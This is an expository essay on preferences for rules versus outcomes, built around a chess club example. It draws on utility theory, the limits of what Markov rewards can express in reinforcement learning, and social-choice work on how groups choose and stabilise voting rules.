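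She would therefore give up lots if she stood to gain enough from the other rule, but her preference for lots is still sincere. Even with the sponsor's money at stake, she would choose lots if her chances were the same under both rules. If v(A) and v(B) were equal, any preference she had between the two rules would come entirely from the results she expected.

We can also measure Vera's preference for drawing lots in chances of winning. If a win is worth 10, she would give up as much as 30 percentage points of her chance of winning to have the pairings drawn by lot, but only 15 if a win is worth 20. She cares about the lots just as much in both cases, but each percentage point is worth twice as much to her in the second.

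### When the two terms do not add up

Now suppose that winning means much less to Vera if the organiser arranged it. With lots, winning beats losing by 10. With the organiser's pairings, it beats losing by only 2:

| | Vera loses | Vera wins |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings by lot | 3 | 13 |
| Organiser's pairings | 0 | 2 |

No sum of the form v(r) + w(x) gives these numbers. In any such sum, the gap between winning and losing would be w(win) − w(loss) in both rows, but here the gaps are 10 and 2. Vera still prefers winning to losing under both rules.

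Her ranking of the four outcomes would not reveal the problem, because a sum can produce the same ranking. She puts a win with lots first, then a loss with lots, then a win with the organiser's pairings, and a loss with the organiser's pairings last. If lots are worth 5 and a win is worth 2, these outcomes add up to 7, 5, 2 and 0.

Gambles reveal that Vera's preferences are not separable. Suppose she can toss either a silver coin or a copper one. With the silver coin, heads means lots and a win, and tails means the organiser's pairings and a loss. With the copper coin, heads means lots and a loss, and tails means the organiser's pairings and a win. Both coins give her an even chance of lots and an even chance of a win, so someone with separable preferences would not mind which she tossed. Vera prefers the silver coin because only it can give her both lots and a win, a combination she values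 highly. The silver coin is worth (13 + 0)/2 = 6.5 to her, and the copper one (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5.

The sizes of the gaps between the agent's utilities matter because the utilities have to fit her choices between gambles. If they only had to put the sure outcomes in order, a gap of 10 would mean no more than a gap of 2. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947 shows how far those choices determine her utilities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states it with four axioms. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), and her preferences don't form cycles (transitivity). If she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after someone mixes the same third gamble into both at the same odds (independence). If she prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good to her as q (continuity).

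An agent who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if she were maximising the average of a utility function, and the function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. We can add a constant to all of Vera's numbers or multiply them all by a positive one, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but a gap five times as large as another remains five times as large. So no change of units will turn her table into a sum. By the theorem, the 3 for lots also means that Vera is indifferent between a certain loss with lots and a gamble with a 3 in 13 chance of a win with lots and otherwise a loss with the organiser's pairings, because both are worth 3 to her.

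We can repair the formula by adding an interaction term, which depends on the rules and the result together. Vera's utility of 13 is then 3 for the drawing of lots, 2 for the title and the money, and 8 for having won them in a properly drawn tournament. The 8 is roughly what Suits would call the value of a win, as opposed to the value of what winners take home. The utility function of a player who wants only the cheque has no such term, because £500 buys her the same things no matter who made the pairings.

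This has two awkward consequences for measuring how much Vera cares about the rules. First, there is no longer a single answer, since lots are worth 3 to her if she loses and 11 if she wins. Second, a larger prize need not tempt her away from lots. If the sponsor's money doubles the gap between winning and losing, to 20 under lots and 4 under the organiser's pairings, the value of lots rises from 7 to 3 + 0.4 × 20 = 11, and that of the organiser's pairings from 1.2 to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The higher stakes strengthen her preference for lots, whereas in the separable case they led her to vote for the organiser's pairings.

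People who design rewards for AI systems often use sums anyway. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) assumes a linear combination of reward terms, partly because this makes the weights easier to interpret and to fit to people's preferences. It follows an older argument that any interactions can go into the terms. For Vera, a designer could add a term that equals 1 if she wins a tournament with lots and 0 otherwise. The total is a sum again, but one of its terms depends on both the rules and the result, so the sum no longer separates them.

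### A rule that no prize outweighs

Otto, another member, would not play in a rigged tournament for any prize. Making v(r) very large doesn't capture this, because a large enough prize would still outweigh it. Making it infinite doesn't work either, because he would then have no reason to prefer a small chance of rigging to a large one.

Otto violates the continuity axiom. He prefers winning a fair tournament to losing one, and losing a fair tournament to playing in a rigged one. The axiom requires that some gamble between a fair win and a rigged tournament be exactly as good to him as a fair loss. No gamble is, because he prefers the fair loss to any gamble with a chance of a rigged tournament, however small.

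Shakerinava and colleagues build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. Hausner showed that someone who satisfies the other three axioms but not continuity can still be described as maximising utility, provided the utility is a list of numbers compared in order. The second number matters only when the first numbers are equal, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. For an agent like Otto, who regards one kind of outcome as worse than any gamble among the others, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough. Each fair outcome gets (0, w), where w is what the result is worth to him, and a rigged tournament gets (−1, 0). If he enters a tournament that has a one in a million chance of being rigged, his first number is −0.000001, which is worse than the 0 he would get from a certain loss in a fair tournament. Adding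 a £1 million prize to the risky tournament would change only the second number, so he would still prefer the certain loss.

This is the priority reading of "subject to playing chess, prefers to win". In this strict form, the preference is extreme. Two real tournaments almost never have exactly the same chance of being rigged, so Otto would always choose the one less likely to be rigged, and his wish to win would hardly ever affect his choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences are appropriate only where no trade-off is possible, and that these cases may be less common in practice.

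Many people who say they would never play in a rigged tournament probably have a threshold instead. They rule out any tournament that seems too likely to be rigged and choose among the rest by their chances of winning. That sounds more sensible than Otto's preference, but it breaks the independence axiom as well as continuity, and it can lead to odd plans. Suppose a player accepts at most a 1% chance of rigging. The village tournament is certainly clean but has a small prize, while the city tournament has a large prize and a 2% chance of rigging, which is over his limit. If he tosses a coin to decide between them, his overall chance of playing in a rigged tournament is exactly 1%, and he has a chance at the large prize, so under a strict threshold he should toss the coin.

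Neither Otto's strictness nor the threshold concerns cheating. Vera could object to rigged tournaments as strongly as Otto does and still take her phone to the toilet, because doing so changes neither the ban nor the pairings.

### Leaving the process in the outcome

In U(r, x), r includes the phone ban and x includes the £500, but neither includes whether Vera herself kept the ban. To represent a compliance preference, we need to describe outcomes in more detail.

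In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argued that preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. For example, a chess player might be pleased when the draw gives him White, which moves first and has a slight advantage, but choose Black if his opponent invites him to pick, even though he would enjoy playing White in both cases.

Gray's lecture slides on Sen's work, in *Optimization and Maximization*, contrast two ways of describing outcomes. A culmination description covers only what the person ends up with, while a comprehensive description also covers how it came about. The description used can affect whether someone passes economists' tests of consistent choice. One such test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, implies that someone who takes x when y is available should not take y on another occasion when x is still available. Suppose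 a player takes a biscuit at the club tea when two are left on the plate, but takes nothing when only one is left. If the outcomes are "biscuit" and "no biscuit", she fails the test. If we count taking the last biscuit as a different outcome from taking one of two, she passes. Sen thinks the theory of maximising can accommodate people like her if we formulate it suitably.

In these terms, x is a culmination outcome, and the pair (r, x) partly describes a comprehensive one. Adding a third entry for whether Vera kept the rules would complete the description for the present purpose. On Saturday she ranked an honest win first, a win with the phone second, and an honest loss third. So the third entry matters to her, but less than the title.

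The economists Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996), in *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation*, start with each person's ranking of pairs, each consisting of a social outcome and the mechanism by which society reaches it. They consider mechanisms made up of rights, which they model as game forms. A game form specifies what each person may do and what follows from each combination of actions, so it is very close to a rule set. In their framework, preferences can affect both which rights people get and how they use them. Vera can want every player to have the right to refuse a draw and also want to refuse the one her opponent has just offered.

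A ranking of pairs contains less information than U(r, x). It would show whether Vera preferred losing to winning whenever the organiser made the pairings, but not that winning is worth five times as much to her when they are drawn by lot.

Ordinary models of mechanism design leave out even the ranking. *Position* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2024) defines the problem so that the agents' utilities depend only on outcomes, while the designer's objective can depend on the mechanism itself. A bidder in such a model can object to the auctioneer showing her sealed bid to a rival if she loses the painting as a result, but not simply because she thinks it's wrong.

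Leaving out preferences for procedures may matter less than it seems, at least for one class of rules. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, define a person's freedom under a mechanism as the menu of outcomes she could get by reporting different preferences, given what everyone else reports. They distinguish freedom from welfare, since the slave of a benevolent master may be well off but have no freedom. But they prove that among strategy-proof mechanisms, in which nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences, one mechanism always gives a person at least as large a menu as another if and only if it never gives her a worse outcome.

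One direction of the proof holds because a strategy-proof mechanism always gives you the best item on your menu, so adding items can't make you worse off. The other direction assumes that any item could be somebody's favourite. If the new menu lacked an item from the old one, anyone whose favourite was that item would do worse under the new mechanism. So when one rule gives everyone a larger menu, a member who values freedom for its own sake and a member who cares only about what she gets will agree on which rule is better. They may disagree when each rule offers something the other lacks.

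### A utility function for any conduct

Once outcomes can include biscuits taken last and phones left at home, it is hard to see where the extra detail should stop. A critic can argue that if we describe outcomes finely enough, we can find a utility function for any conduct. If we assign 1 to every history in which Vera does exactly what she in fact does and 0 to every other, she becomes a perfect maximiser. The same method works for a player who chooses her moves by rolling dice, so we learn nothing about Vera from finding a utility function that fits her behaviour.

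Philosophers call a similar move in ethics consequentializing. Consequentialist theories judge acts by their outcomes alone. A theory that forbids lying even when a lie would do good can take the same form if we count the lie itself as part of the outcome and rank outcomes containing lies very low. For some rules, the ranking also has to depend on who is acting. A player who treats the phone ban as a side constraint won't break it even to prevent ten other people from cheating. To represent her as maximising something, we have to rank one offence of her own as worse, from her point of view, than ten by others. Each of the ten would have a different ranking, with their own offence at the bottom.

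Some philosophers take this to show that the original theories were never opposed. Others reply that the manoeuvre reproduces the theories' verdicts but not the reasons behind them. Someone who won't cheat because her opponents trusted her is not thinking about how to keep a bad event out of the history of the world, even if either thought would lead her to leave her phone in her bag. This reply is convincing as a point about motives, but U(r, x) can still describe choices, since players with either motive choose the same way.

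A better defence of utility functions is that their content comes from the restrictions we place on them. The claim that Vera maximises some function of everything that happens rules out nothing, but the claim that she maximises v(r) + w(x) rules out a preference for the silver coin over the copper one, and her choice refuted that claim. The form with an interaction term is looser, but we can still test it. Once her choices between some gambles have fixed the four numbers in her table, we can use those numbers to predict her choices between all other gambles on those four outcomes. If she chooses otherwise, we can add detail to the outcomes to fit her choices, but that changes the theory. The added detail is easiest to justify when there is independent evidence that she cares about it. Vera's explanation of why lots are fairer is evidence that she cares whether lots are used, but nobody thinks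 she cares whether a game ended on an odd-numbered minute.

The distinction between fitting one course of conduct and fitting a whole set of preferences has an exact counterpart in reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that some reward will always make a given way of behaving the best, as long as the behaviour is free of randomness and depends only on the current situation. They consider this trivial. If the reward must also correctly rank every other way of behaving, many tasks have no suitable reward. They prefer this stricter standard because training rarely finds the very best behaviour, so it matters how the reward ranks imperfect ones.

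Finer descriptions don't help with some preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which people compare three responses from an AI system. Two-thirds prefer the first to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first. A chess club could easily vote this way on blitz, rapid and classical chess, even if every member's own ranking is consistent. A description that doesn't distinguish the three formats wrongly gives them equal scores, but distinguishing them perfectly only reveals the cycle, which no three scores can fit. One could still treat "blitz when the alternative was rapid" and "blitz when the alternative was classical" as different outcomes, but then one could no longer ask which format the club wants.

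### What a step-by-step reward can express

The utility functions so far assign a number to a complete outcome. In reinforcement learning, designers usually assign a reward to each step, based only on the current state and the agent's action. Such a reward is called Markov. The agent tries to maximize the expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a fixed factor γ below 1. The agent's policy is its plan for what to do in each state.

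*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses.

Traffic rules give a similar example with simpler arithmetic. A driver passes through two towns and should keep to the same side of the road in both, but it doesn't matter which side. Let the reward for keeping left be a in the first town and b in the second, and the reward for keeping right be c and d, with any discounting already included. The two acceptable policies earn a + b and c + d, and the two that switch sides earn a + d and c + b. Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d. The acceptable policies therefore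 can't both earn more than both of the unacceptable ones, because their total would then be larger.

Vera's coins depended on the same arithmetic. A Markov reward adds up one term for each town, so it can't capture "the same side in both", which depends on the two towns together. A designer can fix this by including in the current state which side the driver used last, so that the reward can penalise switching. As with the biscuits, this requires a more detailed description, and the designer has to know in advance which details the rule depends on.

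Such tasks are common, at least in very small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. A later paper, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), shows that several Markov rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, including the driver's.

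*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) then identified exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. As restated in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), the result is that the preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The fifth axiom requires, roughly, that putting the same event before two possible futures shrinks the difference in value between them by the factor γ, whatever the event is.

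Vera's preferences fail this condition if γ is fixed. Here the event is the club's announcement of how it will make the pairings, and the futures are winning and losing. These futures differ in utility by 10 if the club announces that it will draw lots, and by 2 if it announces that the organiser will choose. With a fixed γ, the two differences would have to be equal. So a reward for the announcement plus a reward for the result can't represent her preferences unless the record of the result also includes how the pairings were made.

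Another way out is to let the factor depend on the event. Shakerinava and colleagues show that this is possible for preferences that meet a weaker condition, memorylessness. Under this condition, past events may change how much the agent prefers one future to another, or make her indifferent, but they may not reverse her preference. Vera's preferences meet the condition because she still prefers winning to losing after the organiser chooses the pairings. The factor for the organiser's announcement just has to be one-fifth as large as the factor for drawing lots. The preferences of a prouder player, who would rather lose than take a title the organiser had arranged for her, do not meet the condition.

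Otto's preferences can't be reduced to a single Markov reward either. Skalse and Abate prove that one reward can replace several only if the agent balances them in a way that amounts to a weighted sum. A single reward therefore can't express strict priorities or thresholds, except in trivial cases. Abel and Ho list several ways to specify goals that can express more than Markov rewards can, including strict priorities, constraints and formulas about the order of events. Researchers have developed learning algorithms for some of them.

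### Rules about what people could do

A metal detector at the door makes it much harder for anyone to consult a phone. Without it, players might still not use their phones, and every move and every prize could be the same. But Vera would not have had the tournament she voted for, because her preference was about what players are able to do. You can't tell whether that preference was satisfied just from a record of what they did.

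Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey it without ever going back. An ordinary reward depends on what happens, but whether the agent could go back depends on how the environment works.

Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies in the same way. The designer has to work out which states allow a return to the start and then penalise the agent for entering the others. But no single ordinary reward is correct in every environment, unless the task's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. They regard this as a serious limitation, because reinforcement learning is largely meant to let designers specify tasks for environments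 they don't know in detail.

Law-level preferences are often modal, since a rule set also covers moves that nobody makes. A club that changes the stalemate rule has changed its rule set even if no game that season comes close to stalemate. For a single tournament hall, someone could list every place where a player might check a phone unseen and design a reward that penalises leaving any of them unguarded. If the club moved to a hall with a balcony, the list would be out of date, but Vera would still want the same thing.

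## Preferring the rules under which one expects to win

Vera may have voted for the phone ban only because she thinks she is the club's best unaided player. A sceptic can explain every vote on rules this way. In the notation of the previous section, the sceptic thinks v(r) is the same for every rule set, so people compare rules only by the results they expect. Every law-level preference would then be inherited.

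The political scientist William Riker made the best-known argument of this kind in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980). It starts from voting cycles, which can arise when a chess club votes on formats. Suppose a third of the members like blitz best, then rapid, then classical. Another third prefer rapid, then classical, then blitz, and the rest prefer classical, then blitz, then rapid. Whichever format the club adopts, two-thirds of the members would rather have another. According to *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980), theorems from the late 1970s showed that majority voting almost always has this problem unless something restricts people's preferences.

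Real committees do reach decisions, and one explanation is that their procedures stop the cycle. Suppose the chair puts two formats to the vote and then puts the winner against the third. If members always vote for the format they like better, the one that enters last always wins. For example, if the chair holds classical back, blitz beats rapid and then loses to classical, so the club will play classical for as long as the chair keeps to that order.

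Riker's answer was that people choose procedures too. A member who can see that this order leads to classical chess will like the order exactly as much as she likes classical chess. The two-thirds who prefer rapid to classical will vote for an order in which rapid comes last. A different two-thirds will then vote for one in which blitz comes last, and the club cycles again, this time over procedures. Riker called institutions "congealed tastes". In a passage that the blog post *egypt and social choice* (2011) reproduces, he expected people who lose a series of decisions to try to change the rules, often successfully. He thought instability in rules probably just takes longer to show than instability in tastes.

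The argument relies on three unsafe assumptions: that members can foresee what each procedure will produce, that the same people keep losing, and that the rules are easy to change.

### Why losing sides often leave the rules alone

Kenneth Shepsle had helped to develop the idea that procedures stop the cycle. In *The Rules of the Game*, Shepsle (2016) returns to Riker's challenge and argues that legislators may reject a new rule even when they know that most of them would gain from it, if they don't know which of them would. This can happen even if no one is risk-averse. Suppose a new pairing system would benefit 60 of the club's 100 members and harm the other 40 by the same amount each. Forty of the winners know who they are. The remaining 60 members know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose. Each of them is twice as likely to lose as to gain, so all 60 vote no, and the club rejects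 a system that would have benefited most of its members.

Shepsle suggests that something similar protected the filibuster, in which US senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. The Senate made it easier to end debate in 1917 and again in 1975, but many attempts in between failed. Perhaps many senators put up with other senators' filibusters because they expected to need the filibuster themselves often enough, and on matters they cared about enough.

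Uncertainty about the future explains why rules last, but it doesn't support the view that people value rules for their own sake. A senator who keeps the filibuster because she may need it next year is still judging it by its results. Riker claimed that people prefer rules that favor the outcomes they want, and that rules are therefore unstable. Uncertainty weakens only the second claim.

The losing side may also lack the votes to change the rule. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) consider a group that is about to vote on a proposal and could first vote, by the same rule, on whether to change the rule. If a simple majority decides and Vera's side has 40 votes out of 100, it would lose both votes. If 67 votes are required, a side with 60 can neither pass the proposal nor change the rule. The dispute over formats is different because there are three options. When the club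 plays classical chess, the members who like classical least can offer rapid to those who like classical second best, and together they have a majority. So Riker's losers are the greatest threat to a rule when they can win over some of the winning side.

Fiorina and Shepsle note that losers can do more than change the rules. They can also leave, propose something new, or take the matter to another body. Logic doesn't require them to accept defeat, but only some refuse to. Fiorina and Shepsle also warn that the instability in the theorems is a property of a model and may not exist in the committee it describes. Their example is a committee whose decisions seem to follow no pattern until someone notices that each one is exactly what that day's chairman wanted. They report that the disorder the theorems allow did not appear in experiments that gave committees every opportunity to cycle.

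Some rules are much harder to change than others. Some bodies require a two-thirds vote, and leaders may hold a failed attempt against the member who made it. But a determined majority can change a rule easily. Shepsle describes how, in January 1890, Democrats in the US House of Representatives kept demanding roll calls and then staying silent, so that the House seemed to lack a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to do business. On one vote, 161 members said yes, two said no, and 165 Democrats stayed silent. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, had the doors locked and told the clerk to record the silent members as present. The House wrote this practice into its rules about two weeks later. Probably few people on either side had a view about quorums that did not depend on which party benefited.

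Reed's majority broke a rule and then changed it, but legislators often prefer to break a rule without changing it. When the two chambers of Congress pass different versions of a bill, a committee drawn from both negotiates a compromise, which is supposed to lie between the two versions. But a committee full of members from farming districts may set a subsidy higher than either chamber voted for. Any member can object, but a successful objection puts the whole bill at risk, so small breaches usually survive. Shepsle explains that breaking a rule is attractive because it affects only the case at hand, while revising the rule affects every later case. These legislators want the rule to apply to everyone in general but want an exception for themselves today, as Vera did on the day the metal detector was broken.

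### Choosing rules for a long run of decisions

Riker's losers want to change the rules because they know what they are losing. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what rules people would choose before they knew what they would lose. Their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) founded constitutional economics. Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, quotes Buchanan's definition of the field as the study of how rules and institutions work and how people come to choose them.

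Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a club's many future decisions, before anyone knows what they will be. If a few members can decide for everyone, she will often have to pay for things she doesn't want. Buchanan and Tullock call the expected burden of other people's decisions external costs. These are highest if any one member can spend the club's money, and they vanish if every member has a veto. But the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision are also a cost, which rises with the number of people who must agree. She should prefer the threshold that minimizes the sum of the two costs, and this threshold may differ between decisions such as buying biscuits and expelling a member.

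This preference is still entirely inherited from the results she expects, though there are many more of them. But the length of the run changes which rules she will favour. Vera had a 0.6 chance of winning when the organiser, who likes her, made the pairings, and a 0.4 chance when the club drew lots. If she is voting on a rule for the next twenty years, she has to consider later organisers too. Suppose half of them will like her and half will dislike her enough to cut her chance to 0.1. Her average chance under their pairings is then 0.35, so she should vote for lots even if she cares only about winning.

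Buchanan later called this condition the veil of uncertainty. The more general a rule is and the longer it will last, the less anyone can tell whom it will favour, and the easier it should be for people with opposed interests to agree on it. Such agreement matters to Buchanan and Tullock because they want constitutions to rest on everybody's consent.

People who agree on a rule may still break it. Viktor Vanberg and Buchanan distinguish people's interests in rules from their interests in actions, and the two can conflict in an entirely selfish person. Vera voted for the ban because of her interest in rules, but her interest in actions led her to take her phone to the toilet. Uncertainty about the next twenty years makes it easier for her to agree to the ban, but on Saturday she knows that the phone will improve her own position.

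People who want the same things can also disagree about rules because they disagree about what the rules will do. *The Structure of the Models*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, notes that nobody can estimate the costs a rule will impose on him without some idea of how it will work. Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, therefore divide a preference about rules into an interest and a theory. Two members may both want livelier tournaments, while one thinks abolishing draws would produce them and the other expects it to produce seven-hour endgames. They disagree about a question of fact, so they don't need to strike a bargain, and a veil that hides whom the rule will favour won't settle their disagreement. Vanberg and Buchanan connect the idea of politics as a contract mainly with interests, and politics as a dialogue mainly with theories.

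### Three voters and two veils

In 1969, the political scientist Douglas Rae formalized the case for choosing rules under uncertainty. He asked which voting rule would most often give someone the outcome she wants if she doesn't know what proposals are coming or how anyone will vote on them, and he concluded that it was simple majority rule. Michael Taylor's *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (1969) shows mathematically that no other rule does as well.

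Suppose Vera is one of three voters, each of whom favours a proposed change with probability one half, independently of the others. She is more likely to get her way under majority rule than under a rule that requires unanimity for change. Under majority rule, she loses only when both of the others disagree with her, which happens a quarter of the time, so her chance of getting her way is 0.75. Under unanimity, she always gets her way when she opposes the change, because she can block it. When she favours it, she needs both of the others to agree, which also happens a quarter of the time. She is equally likely to favour or oppose the change, so her overall chance is the average of 1 and 0.25, or 0.625.

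Even cautious people may prefer majority rule to a rule that makes change more difficult. If each of the three voters opposes change nine times out of ten, Vera gets her way with probability 0.91 under majority rule and 0.901 under unanimity. As Barbera and Jackson explain, if all the voters are equally cautious, any one of them is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller whenever they divide. A voter's preference between the rules depends on whether she is more cautious than the others.

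Suppose instead that Vera knows the other two always want the opposite of what she wants. Under majority rule she never gets her way. If change needs unanimity, she still never gets a change she favours, but she can block every change she opposes, so she gets her way half the time. Her preference between the rules has reversed, although the rules and her values have not changed. We would expect an inherited preference to behave like this.

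Buchanan's veil hides less than the better-known "veil of ignorance" in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society when they know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their class, their talents, or even what they value in life. Behind Buchanan's veil, Vera still knows who she is. She can't tell how she will vote in ten years' time, but she knows that she is quick and that a rule in favour of three-minute games will probably go on suiting her for as long as she plays. Buchanan's veil hides the chance events of the future but not lasting advantages, while Rawls's hides both.

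If two allies will always outvote a third member, and everybody knows who is who, the veil of uncertainty has no effect on their choice of voting rule. The allies want majority rule and the third member wants unanimity. Behind the veil of ignorance, none of them would know whether she was an ally or the third member.

| What Vera knows | Her chance under majority rule | Her chance if change needs unanimity |
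|---|---|---|
| All three vote independently, each way equally often | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| The other two always oppose her | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two of the three always oppose the third, and she may be any of them | 0.67 | 0.5 |

The last line assumes that she has an equal chance of being each person, as in Harsanyi's account of ethical preferences. Her average chance of getting her way is two-thirds under majority rule, because the allies always get theirs, and one half if change needs unanimity, so she should choose majority rule. Rawls did not think that people behind his veil could put probabilities on who they would turn out to be. He argued that they should choose so as to make the worst position as good as possible. The worst position has a chance of 0 under majority rule and one half under unanimity, so someone who applied his test to this small case would choose unanimity. Two people may therefore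 disagree even when the same facts are hidden from them, because they may treat risk differently.

Even with equal chances, the argument for majority rule depends on how much people care. Suppose getting her way is always worth 10 to the odd one out, whoever she is, and getting their way is worth 1 to each of the allies. Behind the veil, majority rule is then worth 0.67 and unanimity 2. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, find more generally that majority rule is often best for voters who don't yet know what they will want, but that other rules can be better for everyone when the voters' preferences are correlated.

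### Who decides how to decide

A vote on the voting rule needs a voting rule of its own. Buchanan and Tullock saw this problem and asked, in a passage that Barbera and Jackson quote, "How is the rule itself chosen?" Barbera and Jackson think that Buchanan and Tullock then avoid the question by concentrating on full consent.

The US Senate ran into the same question in 1975. Its standing rules required two-thirds of the senators voting to end debate on a rule change. Reformers who wanted to weaken the filibuster argued that the Constitution lets each chamber determine its own rules, and moved to let a simple majority end this debate. Opponents replied that the old rules were still in force, including the rule about changing rules. The Vice President, Nelson Rockefeller, let a majority decide. Senator James Allen of Alabama asked how the Senate could follow the procedure in a motion it had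 not yet passed. He had a point logically, but the reformers had the votes, and the Senate then adopted a compromise that lowered the threshold for ending ordinary debates to three-fifths of the whole Senate.

One way to stop the regress is to look for rules that would survive a vote under themselves. Barbera and Jackson describe a voting rule by the number of votes needed to pass a change, and call it self-stable if no alternative rule would get that many votes to replace it. In one of their examples, ten voters know their general leanings but not how they will vote on future proposals. Four are conservatives, who each favour a given change with probability 0.01, and six are reformers, who each favour it with probability 0.99.

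The reformers' favourite threshold is 4. If exactly four people support a change, they are almost certainly all reformers. A reformer then has nearly a two-thirds chance of being one of them, so she wants the change to pass. If only three support it, she is slightly more likely to be against it. By similar reasoning, the conservatives' favourite threshold is 8. If the group starts with simple majority rule, which requires six votes, the six reformers have just enough votes to lower the threshold to 4. But then the four conservatives have enough to raise it again. The only self-stable thresholds are 7 and 8, which the reformers don't have enough votes to change.

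Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three are evenly balanced between change and no change, and want a threshold of 2 votes. The other two are more cautious, and want thresholds of 3 and 4. If the threshold is 3, the first three voters lower it to 2. The two cautious voters can then raise it back to 3. The group can alternate between the two thresholds forever. This is the kind of instability Riker expected, even though these voters choose between only two options each time and don't yet know which they will prefer.

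Many real constitutions avoid this by making their own rules harder to change than ordinary laws. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing that rule, is self-stable in every group their model covers. Majority rule gives the group as a whole its way most often, so any other threshold that helps some members must hurt another, who can veto the change. A voting rule is less secure when it can be changed by a smaller majority than it requires. California once required two-thirds of the vote to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but only a simple majority to change that requirement. In 2000 a proposition to lower the threshold to 55% passed with 53.4%, too small a share to approve a bond under either the old threshold or the new one.

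A rule's being protected in this way is not evidence that people like it. In the group of ten, requiring unanimity would preserve a threshold of 4, which the conservatives dislike, or a threshold of 8, which the reformers dislike. The members might think either threshold unfair and still be unable to get rid of it.

Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, sets a harder test, in which a rule must choose itself when the group uses it to choose among rival rules. Suppose nine club members are picking a format. Four rank blitz first, rapid second and classical third. Three rank rapid first, then classical, then blitz, and two rank classical first, then rapid, then blitz. Under a most-votes rule, where the format with the most first choices wins, the club plays blitz. If the top two go to a run-off, rapid beats blitz by five votes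 to four. When the members use the most-votes rule to choose between these two rules, the four who like blitz best vote for the most-votes rule, and the other five, who prefer rapid to blitz, vote for the run-off, which wins. *Self-selective social choice functions*, a later paper, describes such a rule as inconsistent because it "rejects itself according to its own rationale".

Koray proves that only dictatorial rules pass this test for every possible set of preferences, among rules that treat all the options alike and pick any option everyone ranks first. A dictatorship always chooses itself because no other rule can give the dictator anything better. If the club does whatever Vera wants, for example, she gains nothing by choosing a different rule for it.

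Whether this means fair rules can't survive depends on what counts as surviving. Koray's rule must win a contest against its rivals, whereas a self-stable rule only has to avoid being voted out. Barbera and Jackson cite the special standing of the existing rule as one of the main differences between the two approaches. Most clubs don't reconsider how they vote at every meeting. Both results also assume that people judge rules only by what they get from them. If some of the nine members had thought the most-votes rule fairer, it might have survived.

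### What a selfish person chooses behind a veil

The same assumption limits what we can conclude from a choice behind a veil. Rawls describes the people behind his veil as taking no interest in one another's interests. Each wants as much as possible for herself, and has to consider every position because she can't tell which is hers. Rawls assumed this because he wanted principles of justice that did not depend on people being generous. Similarly, a player who cared deeply about equal treatment and one who cared only about getting her way would both choose majority rule at 0.75 over unanimity at 0.625, as Vera does.

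Behind a veil, therefore, self-interested people choose impartially. This is useful to anyone designing a constitution, but the veil removes the differences that would show whether somebody also has a procedural preference. Lifting the veil restores them. If Vera learns that the other two will always oppose her and she still supports majority rule, she is giving up a one-in-two chance of getting her way for no chance at all, so the results she expects can't be her reason. Agreeing to go behind a veil may also be evidence of a procedural preference. A member who knows she would gain by waiting, but votes to fix the tie-break rule before the entries are in, is passing up an advantage, though she may only be worried about what the others would say.

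Barbera and Jackson remark that a group could choose its first voting rule before anyone knew their own leanings, but that only self-stable rules would last once people knew them. Majority rule would not last among the ten voters, because the six reformers would lower the threshold. By Barbera and Jackson's formula, this would raise each reformer's chance of getting her way from about 95% to about 99%. But lowering the threshold takes all six votes, so majority rule would stay if one reformer valued it more than those four percentage points.

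## What people and companies choose when fair rules cost them the win

Experimenters have used two methods to look for people like the reformer who would give up four percentage points to keep majority rule. One is to offer a choice between rules that should pay the same, so anyone with a preference must have a reason besides money. The other is to make the fairer option cost money and see who still chooses it.

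### Rules that pay the same

Many of these experiments use small bargaining games. In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything, so refusing costs her the money she was offered.

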